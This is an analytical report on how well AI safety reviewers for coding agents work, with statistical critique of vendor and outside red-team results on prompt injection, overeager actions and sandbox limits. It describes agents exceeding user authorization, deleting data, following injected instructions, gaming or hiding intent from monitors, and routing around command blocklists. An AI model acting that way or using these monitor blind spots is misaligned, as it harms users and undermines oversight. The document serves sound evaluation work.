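Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias depended on where the action appeared, so the remedy is to copy the action into a new context and present it as someone else's. Auto mode and Auto-review both use a separate call, which should avoid most of the problem. But a vendor can save money by requesting the review at the end of the agent's own conversation, because the server can reuse text it has already processed. This is another reason to ask Anthropic what its server-side reviewer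 sees.

In the study, the bias often disappeared when models rated actions that another model or a person had written, so testing a reviewer on a fixed set of examples can make a self-checking agent look better than it is. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and say they don't know how large the effect is in long, realistic sessions.

### Reviewing finished code

A reviewer can also check an agent's work after it is done. Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor sell both agents that write pull requests and tools that review them. A review tool reads the proposed changes and comments on problems, and a developer or another agent then decides what to change. GitHub's Copilot code review runs at the "Balanced" effort level by default and accepts custom instructions about what to look for. OpenAI has also released tools that add review by a second model to coding assistants.

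A reviewer has more time to check a pull request than a single command, and testing can still catch a missed bug before it reaches users. But a pull request can contain many defects, and the reviewer has to find them without a particular action to judge.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether developers should have one company's model review another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. The reviewer couldn't run the code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

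| Who wrote the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it came from another company. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts led to 26 more passes and 5 new failures, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts led to 3 more passes and 13 new failures. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts by almost 13 points, so even a separate call to the same model can be useful. Claude working alone scored slightly higher than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, at about half the cost per task.

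These were short, self-contained puzzles, and the reviewer rewrote the program instead of commenting on it. A reviewer that can only comment or block can't break working code directly, but a developer or agent may break it by following the reviewer's bad advice.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examined whether different models find different errors. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. The weakest outside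 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better on its own than a same-model review.

Starting a fresh conversation made little difference in Song's experiment. Song tested whether models could find planted errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues had them rate the risk of an action, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Song's experiment is also weaker evidence. Song, the only author, found problems in the records of the same-model reviews, excluded one run whose origin was uncertain and couldn't verify the rest.

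AI reviewers miss most defects in realistic pull requests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 584 pull requests from real software projects, each containing a known defect, and tested eight review agents, running on four underlying models, as well as Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist. The best agents found about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. People had reported these defects after the projects merged the code, so the original reviewers had probably missed them too, and the rates may be lower than for ordinary bugs. Three language models scored the results, and mistakes they share could have affected the figures.

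A reviewer with that detection rate gives limited reassurance. If 10% of a team's pull requests contain this kind of defect and the reviewer catches a third of them, about 7% of the pull requests that pass review will still contain it. This assumes that the reviewer never raises a false alarm.

False alarms cause their own problems when another agent acts on them. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, tried to repair 25 pull requests that broke set rules. Feedback from GitHub's Copilot code review didn't significantly change how often they succeeded, though the comparison excludes one of these pull requests, which Copilot repeatedly failed to review. On 5 other pull requests with nothing to repair, each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments.

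The researchers used Copilot's default settings with no custom instructions, so it looked for general problems rather than violations of those particular rules. A team that writes its rules into the review instructions might get better results. Another system in the study, which gave more specific feedback, raised the repair rate for both models.

Good automated tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's reading of the code. A company with a limited budget may get more from running them on every change than from paying for another model to review the code. But if the agent wrote the tests, they may be based on the same misunderstandings as the code.

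### The case for using the same vendor

The vendor has information that an outside company lacks. OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning its agent produces before acting, and Trębacz and colleagues recommend monitoring that reasoning to catch a model that is concealing its intent. They also watch for Codex trying to game the reviewer. But Auto-review doesn't receive the hidden reasoning, so this access helps the vendor's wider monitoring more than the reviewer's individual decisions.

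Review by the same vendor can also be faster and cheaper, because the vendor can run the check inside its own service. This matters when an agent takes hundreds of actions. The customer doesn't have to send its code and conversations to a second company that could leak them too.

Finally, the vendor knows how its agents tend to go wrong. Anthropic built its overeager-action test from incidents in its own log, and OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with approvals its own staff had given. An outside reviewer would have to learn about these failures from much less data. But the vendor knows only about the failures it has noticed, and a reviewer built around them may miss the same ones the vendor missed.

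For most routine actions, these advantages probably outweigh the modest gain in independence from using another company's model, especially if that model is weaker. Independence matters more for actions that could cause serious damage. A second company's reviewer doesn't depend on the vendor's training choices, and a faulty update from the vendor won't change both models at once. Using a different model could also offer some protection if copies of a misaligned model covered for one another, a possibility that Khullar and colleagues discuss but did not observe.

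Before paying for a second reviewer, a company could run both reviewers on 100 defects or dangerous actions from its own records and count the cases that both miss. If each misses 17, they would share about 3 misses with independent errors and about 10 with a correlation of 0.5. With only 100 cases, the count could easily be off by 5 or 6, so a small difference between two candidate reviewers wouldn't mean much.

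## Reading the vendor's own test results

Few customers will test a reviewer model on their own cases before they use it, so most will rely on the error rates the vendor publishes. Anthropic's figures for auto mode, from March 2026, and OpenAI's for Auto-review, from April, are the most detailed. Each rate measures the reviewer on one set of actions, so readers need to know how the vendor chose those actions, how many there were and who decided which were dangerous.

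### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Anthropic used three collections of test cases. Two came from its employees' work with Claude Code: 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, such as sending it to an outside address or pushing it to an untrusted server, many disguised. Anthropic published the rates in this table, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the number of cases.

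| Test cases | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 invented leaks | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about 9 misses. If those cases were a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% interval for the true miss rate would run from about one in eleven to almost one in three. This interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, allowing for chance. Anthropic would need roughly 220 cases to know the rate to within 5 percentage points. It says the collection is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to notice and label it.

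Tests of coding agents often use small samples, so it helps when results include an interval for the pass rate. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), for example, reports that one version of Claude Code passed 34 of 45 tasks and gives an interval of 61.3% to 85.8%.

The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average of several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. The 17% could be an average too, in which case "9 misses" is only the nearest whole number.

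The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic picked the cases. An overeager action entered the collection only if somebody noticed it, and the experiment with 1,053 testers showed that people often don't. The collection may therefore lack the actions that look most innocent. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs. A product tends to score better on cases used to develop it than on new ones, so this could also make the real miss rate higher than 17%.

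The false-block rate is based on far more cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the roughly 40 blocked calls were harmless. Nor does it say whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and project edits, which normally skip the reviewer. If it counted those, the false-block rate for the shell commands that do need review would be higher than 0.4%.

The two columns of rates also show the second stage's trade-off. It removes about 810 false blocks for every 10,000 harmless calls, but it also released 39 of the 982 invented leaks that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted that trade-off for all its customers, and a company with very sensitive data might have chosen differently.

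### When the reviewer mistakes a remark for consent

As in the "Clean up the PR" case, most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of one earlier action as a standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but found that each change it tried would "cost more than it gains".

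With about 9 misses, "most" may mean only five or six cases. The explanation is still plausible, because the reviewer has to allow risky actions that the user really wants, and it can judge what the user wants only from the conversation. The explanation may also help show why auto mode did better on the invented leaks than on the overeager actions, since an invented leak may come with fewer remarks from the user that resemble permission. The difference is probably real, because the intervals for the two groups don't overlap.

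Users can reduce the risk by naming what they want changed and what they want left alone. Anthropic has since told the reviewer model that an approval should name the specific danger. Its August announcement did not include a new miss rate for overeager actions, so there is no public evidence of how much the stricter rule helped.

The 17% also measures only the reviewer, so damage that never reaches the reviewer wouldn't count as a miss. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits and examined 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which skipped review. The miss rate was 81.0% over all the actions and 70.3% over the 160 that the reviewer saw, and a vendor could accurately publish either figure. Both rates are high because the tasks were meant to be hard, so they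 don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, Auto-review refused 7 of the 720 that reached it. Trębacz and colleagues report this as an approval rate of about 99% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions. Both figures are correct, but the second is higher because it includes the 9,280 actions that Auto-review never saw. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the proportions depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

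The snapshot can't show whether any of the 7 refusals prevented harm. OpenAI separately tested Auto-review on requests that its staff had approved in March 2026 and found that it would have approved 99.1% of them. At that rate, Auto-review would refuse six or seven of 720 requests even if staff would have approved them all. The remaining 0.9% isn't exactly a false-block rate, because staff may have carelessly approved some requests that Auto-review was right to refuse.

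For dangerous actions, OpenAI relied partly on invented cases because its own traffic contains few of them. It reports the share that Auto-review caught:

| Test cases | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injections: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
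| Prompt injections, with destructive deletion and data tampering added | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a set of agent sessions | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The third row comes from a footnote. Counting every category of prompt injection raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%, so Auto-review must have done much worse on the added categories. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases those categories contained, so we can't calculate how much worse. Auto-review caught about 81% of the added cases if they made up half of the total, but only about 54% if they made up a fifth.

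Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may well be right, since deleting a temporary file hardly matters. But if some cases were harmless, OpenAI could have removed them from every category and recalculated the rate. Instead, the headline figure leaves out two whole categories, including any serious deletions in them. The 90.2% is more useful to a customer who worries about lost data.

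OpenAI doesn't give the size of any of these collections, so outsiders can't calculate confidence intervals. A rate of 90.3% could mean 28 catches out of 31 (an interval of about 75% to 97%) or 903 out of 1,000 (88% to 92%). The MonitoringBench scoring is also generous. A session counts as caught if Auto-review would have refused any action in it, even if the refusal came after the damage or concerned a harmless step.

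OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is within the confidence interval for Anthropic's 17%, so the figures couldn't establish which reviewer is better even if both tests had used the same kind of cases, instead of invented cases in one and real cases in the other.

OpenAI is fairly open about what Auto-review can't do. Trębacz and colleagues warn that reviews can be misled and that models can hide their intent, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. OpenAI adds in its manual that Auto-review is more likely to err in unusual or hostile conditions. Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so the detection rates apply to about 7% of the actions in the snapshot. If the agent destroys a file that the sandbox lets it write to, the damage doesn't affect any rate in the table.

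### What the error rates mean in use

A miss rate and a false-block rate are more useful when combined with the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous. Neither company publishes one, so this example assumes 100 dangerous actions among 100,000 that agents send to a reviewer with auto mode's launch error rates. The reviewer catches 83, misses 17 and blocks about 400 harmless actions, so only about one in six of its blocks stops a dangerous action.

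If d is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the share of blocks that stop a dangerous action is:

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

The result changes greatly with the base rate, even though the reviewer is equally good in every row:

| Dangerous actions in 100,000 (assumed) | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that stop a dangerous action |
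|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

The number of misses is uncertain even when the base rate is known. If 100 actions are dangerous, the interval from Anthropic's 52 cases allows for 9 to 30 misses.

Four hundred false blocks may be a small nuisance, because they are only one in every 250 reviewed actions and the agent usually finds another way to continue. They matter more to a person who has to decide which blocked actions to allow. When five out of six blocks are false alarms, that person may start approving them out of habit, which is how approval fatigue began.

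The base rate also makes a count of blocks poor evidence that a reviewer works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a block since mid-May, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session in which the reviewer checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. If Gusto's sessions are typically about that long, false blocks alone could produce the figure. To show that the reviewer works, Anthropic would need to report how many of the blocks were correct.

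Reviewers of finished code face a much higher base rate. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) assumes that 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, based on 6,973 test-passing patches to Django, a web framework. It then uses the reviewer's error rates to calculate what share of accepted patches are correct. At that base rate, a reviewer with auto mode's two error rates would be right in about 98% of its refusals. Vendors could do the same calculation for agent actions if they published how often their agents attempt something dangerous.

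### The comparison of flagged sessions

Error rates on prepared cases don't show whether customers suffer less harm, so Anthropic tried to find out from sessions of real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

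Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic presents this under the heading "Auto mode prevents more harmful actions", and Help Net Security wrote that manual approval was more than twice as likely to result in such actions. Both treat the mode as the cause of the difference. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional on most plans, so the people who chose it may have done different work from those who didn't. In March, Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Customers who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for the sessions in which an agent could damage a production system. Manual sessions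 would contain more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well.

The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Developers who already produced more may have adopted auto mode sooner.

How sessions were selected could also distort the comparison. If 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, 63 in each might have caused serious, unrequested harm, all of which the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions could trigger more flags for harmless behavior because they run longer and contain more actions. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger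 without the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so it's also unclear whether the difference is due to chance. If each group had 200 sessions, the percentages would mean about 13 harmful sessions in one and 5 in the other, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. If each had 2,000, the counts would be 126 and 48, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

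Using a model as the grader is a bigger problem for the percentages than for the comparison between them. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), two models graded the same answers with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored one measure 0.33 points lower on average than GPT-4o, but both ranked the tested models in the same order. A stricter or more lenient grader could similarly have changed both the 6.3% and the 2.4% while leaving a gap between them. The gap would be in doubt if the grader treated the two modes differently, for example because its input showed that a user had clicked to approve an action. Anthropic doesn't say whether the input showed this or whether people checked any of the grades.

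The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than approval prompts as most people use them, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. Anthropic could get stronger evidence by making Manual mode the default for a random share of new users for a few weeks, then comparing the harm in all sessions from the two groups, including sessions from users who later switched modes.

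### Questions to ask about any safety table

A vendor should report who labelled its test cases and, if a model did, how often people agreed with it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a model to estimate the share of security rules in CLAUDE.md files that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce, and the model put it at 16.6%. Two people then labelled a sample of 180 rules without seeing the model's answers or each other's, and their labels supported a much lower share. The model had counted a rule as enforceable whenever it mentioned a command or file that a permission rule could block, even if the permission rule couldn't capture the full condition. Human labels can also be wrong, particularly when they are approvals that busy employees gave while working.

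The results in a vendor's table depend on which alternative the product is compared with, and Anthropic has changed its comparison. In March, it described auto mode as a large improvement on running with no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August, it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts and concluded that auto mode did as well or better on every measure. Both statements can be true, because most people don't approve carefully. But a team that does read its prompts, or that could cut off the agent's network access instead, should look for a comparison with what it would otherwise do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode beats constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He says he is now looking for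 ways to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Test results apply to the version the vendor tested, which may have changed since. Since March, Anthropic has changed the model behind its reviewer and some of the rules, such as the one against pushing to the main branch, so the old and new rates would not be quite comparable. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that on 5 August OpenAI changed Auto-review's default settings for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's April table is therefore out of date for at least those models.

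*Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark by outside researchers, reports versions well. The researchers tested three Claude models with Claude Code 2.1.206. That version couldn't run the newer Opus 5, so they used 2.1.220 for that model alone, explained why and recorded which results the change affected. A customer can ask a vendor for the same detail, and for a new test whenever the reviewer changes. Anthropic said in March that it would keep adding to its set of 52 overeager actions, so its customers can also ask how many the set now contains and how many of them the current reviewer misses.

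## Comparing vendor claims with tests by outsiders

Outsiders have also tested the reviewer models, and their results for auto mode differ widely. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, all 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models failed. Outside researchers who ran a test on their own initiative found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The difference comes more from which cases each team chose than from who funded the tests.

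### Apollo Research and the held-out attacks

In a commissioned two-week test, Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode's reviewer blocked them. The attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

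That figure alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic had seen some of the attacks and could have tuned the reviewer to them. On the held-out set, which Anthropic never saw, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

If the old reviewer missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the new one would catch 60 of them but let through about 18 of the other 880. Its miss rate would be 7.8%, close to the combined 7%, so most of the improvement seems to apply to unfamiliar attacks too.

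Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used. With 100 held-out attacks, the same percentages would mean about 6 new catches and 2 new misses, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,000, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the stronger reviewer blocked more harmless actions. The held-out attacks came from the same testers as the shared ones, so they probably resembled the shared ones more than an unrelated group's attacks would.

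Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real work, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the reviewer's weak points and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### Trajectory Labs and prompt injection

In the Trajectory Labs test of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible, harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials. The firm ran each scenario ten times per model, using Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. It also ran the scenarios with the reviewers off, in Claude Code's Bypass permissions mode and Codex's Full Access mode:

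| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results are poor evidence for the claim in Anthropic's heading, "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk", because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode. If the 0.09% is the average for the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and a fall from 2 to 0 could easily be chance. The results are stronger evidence for Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from about 137 to 42 out of 720. They also suggest that the Claude models themselves resist this kind of attack better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

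Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so that every model in the comparison faced them for the first time. It is unclear which models this favored. The newer Claude models may share weaknesses with Opus 4.7, which would have made the test harder for them, or Anthropic may already have trained them to resist the attacks that worked on Opus 4.7.

For browser tasks, both products used a connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measurement of the models, not the complete products. Success rates also differed between browser tasks with screenshots and tasks where tools returned text, and OpenAI's models did worse in the browser. The overall 5.83% may therefore not apply to a team that uses Codex only in a terminal.

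### How much 720 failed attacks can prove

A run of failures never proves that the true success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper end of the 95% range is the value of p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The answer is roughly 3/n. For 720 independent attempts it is about 0.4%.

The 720 attempts weren't independent, because they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. Repeating an attack shows whether it works some of the time, which is useful because models don't always respond the same way. It doesn't show whether a different attack would work. For that question the sample is only 72, so the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

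The best figure probably lies between those two. If the outcomes of repeated runs have a correlation of ρ, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would give 131 independent attempts and a limit of 2.3%. Nobody can estimate the correlation for the Claude models from these results, because every attempt failed.

The same issue affects OpenAI's result. The 42 successes could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as 5. If only 5 scenarios were vulnerable for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude, that would be only borderline evidence that the two differ.

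Even the 4% limit depends on the scenarios being a random sample of the attacks a customer will face. Real attackers don't choose at random. They can keep looking until they find an attack that works, then use it on many people. In August 2026, a security researcher demonstrated an attack that was not among the scenarios and that succeeded in most trials.

### A comparison with a rival, paid for by one side

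Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where a poor result for Codex helped Anthropic's case. The setup wasn't obviously unfair to OpenAI, since the scenarios were new to Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models ran at "high". But Anthropic could have withheld the comparison if it had lost.

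The result for Codex was also out of date when it appeared. Anthropic says in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the result. Customers choosing between the two products would need a test of both current versions.

Willison had heard a similar claim a month earlier, when Anthropic's Cat Wu told him at a conference that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". After reading the August announcement, he wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted a coding agent security disaster in 2026 and said he would like to be proved wrong.

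He doubted, for example, that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run an outside package that steals data. The command looks like routine development work, so a reviewer that doesn't know what the package contains has little reason to block it. The Caper experiments support his concern, since auto mode blocked harmful tools no more often than harmless ones when the danger was inside the tool.

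### The stress test on ambiguous requests

In their stress test, Ji and colleagues examined whether auto mode stops the agent from doing more than users authorized. The 128 requests come from users with an ordinary goal who leave some detail open, and none involves an attacker. The researchers submitted their paper on 4 April 2026, eleven days after auto mode launched, so the results apply to the first version.

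Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary by an AI news outlet, describes a test built around four jobs: cleaning up branches, canceling a job, restarting a service and removing old build files. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the request for each job, varying its clarity (four levels), how much the action could affect (four levels) and the risk (two levels). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the agent and took 253 state-changing actions. Claude Opus judged whether each one was authorized, and people checked the judgments.

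The published rates make it possible to work out what happened to each group of actions:

| | Unauthorized, blocked | Unauthorized, let through | Authorized, blocked | Authorized, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 actions that the reviewer saw | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

Of 142 unauthorized actions, 115 got through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Nearly half of those misses were file edits that skipped review.

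The first row is more worrying because the reviewer blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it saw and 32% of the authorized ones. A block on these requests was therefore no evidence that the agent had overstepped.

The reviewer seems to have reacted to how dangerous an action looked. According to Machine Heart, the miss rate was 94.4% for requests that affected a single object and 77.6% for those with the widest reach. When the researchers changed the setting from low-risk development to an important shared environment, the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. That kind of caution is useful against a mass deletion, but not when the agent cancels a colleague's job, because the command looks just like one that cancels the user's own.

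The 81% may not apply to everyday work. Ji and colleagues chose cases where authorized and unauthorized actions differ only slightly. Many of the unreviewed edits also happened because the expected command-line tool was missing, so the agent changed the underlying files instead. This happened most when the task was to remove build files, where the miss rate was 92.9%. In a company where the normal tools work, more of these actions would go through the shell and reach the reviewer. The correct answer to an ambiguous request is also debatable, and an Anthropic model made the first judgment.

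The reviewer has also changed since then, and four jobs are a narrow basis for conclusions about all ambiguous requests. In July, Ji and other colleagues published *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which applies the same 32 combinations to 69 kinds of task, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The tasks include deleting old branches, undoing a faulty change and clearing a lock that may no longer be in use.

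### What a reviewer would allow if the agent asked

A low rate of successful attacks can come from a good reviewer or from an agent that never attempts the harmful action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by leaving the agent's judgment out of the test. It presents a reviewer or other defense with actions that a task doesn't need and records which ones the defense allows.

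In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. The agent needs to read the notice, list the scheduled payments and change the right one. It doesn't need to open a different file or redirect another payment to a stranger. Their software, Ajar, builds such unneeded actions from the tasks in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging.

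Some unneeded actions matter much more than others, so each one has a weight. Reading the wrong file counts as 1, while an irreversible action that involves money or another person counts as 27. The score, which the researchers call over-privilege leakage, is:

total weight of the unneeded actions allowed / total weight of all unneeded actions

A defense that allows everything scores 1 and one that blocks everything scores 0. The researchers also measured how much each defense reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

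| Defense | Over-privilege leakage | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 0.30 | −3.4 |
| AC4A | 0.11 | −35.1 |
| Progent | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | −21.6 |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | −11.3 |

Auto mode restricted the agent least, scoring only slightly better than the 0.36 of a list of permitted tools with no limits on how the agent uses them. But it interfered with ordinary work less than any of the others except Progent, a research system that writes an allowlist for each task and updates it as results arrive. Progent's result suggests that tighter limits needn't disrupt work much, at least on tasks as well defined as these.

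The 0.30 differs from a miss rate as Anthropic uses the term, because Anthropic built auto mode to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and an unnecessary look at a bank balance is none of these. When the researchers counted every action equally, auto mode's score rose to 0.54, so auto mode was stricter with more harmful actions.

Their count of attacks is easier to interpret. Each planted instruction in AgentDojo requires the agent to take particular actions. Auto mode would have allowed every action needed for 74 of 581 attacks (13%), compared with 3% to 8% for the other four defenses. So even if an attacker had persuaded the agent, auto mode would have stopped most of these attacks. The Trajectory Labs test couldn't measure this, because the Claude models almost never attempted what the attacker wanted. Sharma and colleagues had the same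 problem, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer works on their agent even without a defense. They therefore couldn't have used a success rate of zero to judge the defenses.

The method has weaknesses. Auto mode isn't available separately from Claude Code, so the researchers had to get the agent to propose each action, and it didn't always comply. The reviewer also saw each action without the calls that would normally come before it. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules about what each task needs. The tasks also weren't software development, the main use Anthropic built auto mode for.

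The researchers also repeated the test with identical inputs. Between any two runs, auto mode changed its decision on 4% to 5% of the actions. A customer who tries a dangerous action once and sees it blocked can't be sure it will be blocked the next time.

### What enforced limits stop and what they cost

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the older protections that surround a reviewer, such as network limits and lists of forbidden commands. The researchers ran 2,500 trials, using 23 coding tasks in six products: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. Each task had a legitimate goal and could be completed safely, but its environment contained misleading text or malicious files. The researchers turned one protection on or off at a time and checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack had any effect.

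| Setting | Attack success with it off | Attack success with it on | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval, which skips confirmations | 29.2% | 95.6% | More tasks completed |
| Network limits | 57.1% | 0.8% | 24.5 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 34.0 percentage points fewer tasks completed |

Network limits had the clearest benefit. Read-only mode also stopped most of the attacks, but it prevented more useful work, and there were far fewer attacks for it to stop. Lists of allowed or forbidden commands also reduced the effects of attacks. Lists of allowed commands slightly reduced the amount of useful work done, while lists of forbidden commands slightly increased it. Both kinds of list left gaps, because an agent could sometimes reach a forbidden result through a different tool or command that was still permitted.

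The rise from 29.2% to 95.6% shows how dangerous it can be to remove confirmations and put nothing in their place. It doesn't show what happens when a reviewer model replaces them, or how well a tired person would have answered the prompts.

Zhu and colleagues used the same model, GLM-5.2, in every product so that differences between models wouldn't affect the comparison. Their figures are therefore better evidence about the protections than about Claude Code or Codex as most customers use them. If a model resisted injections more often, fewer attacks would succeed even without the network limit, so the limit would prevent fewer attacks.

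The lost work matters because users may turn off a protection that keeps getting in the way. *Permission Denied* measured this loss without planting any attacks. In its tests, 12 combinations of model and harness attempted 89 command-line tasks under three policies. The loosest policy gave the agent full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The next removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to an allowlist and made most of the file system read-only.

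Under the strictest policy, the task success rate of every combination fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost of running it rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop and cost 21% more. A company therefore can't rely on a model's scores in an open environment when choosing one for a restricted environment.

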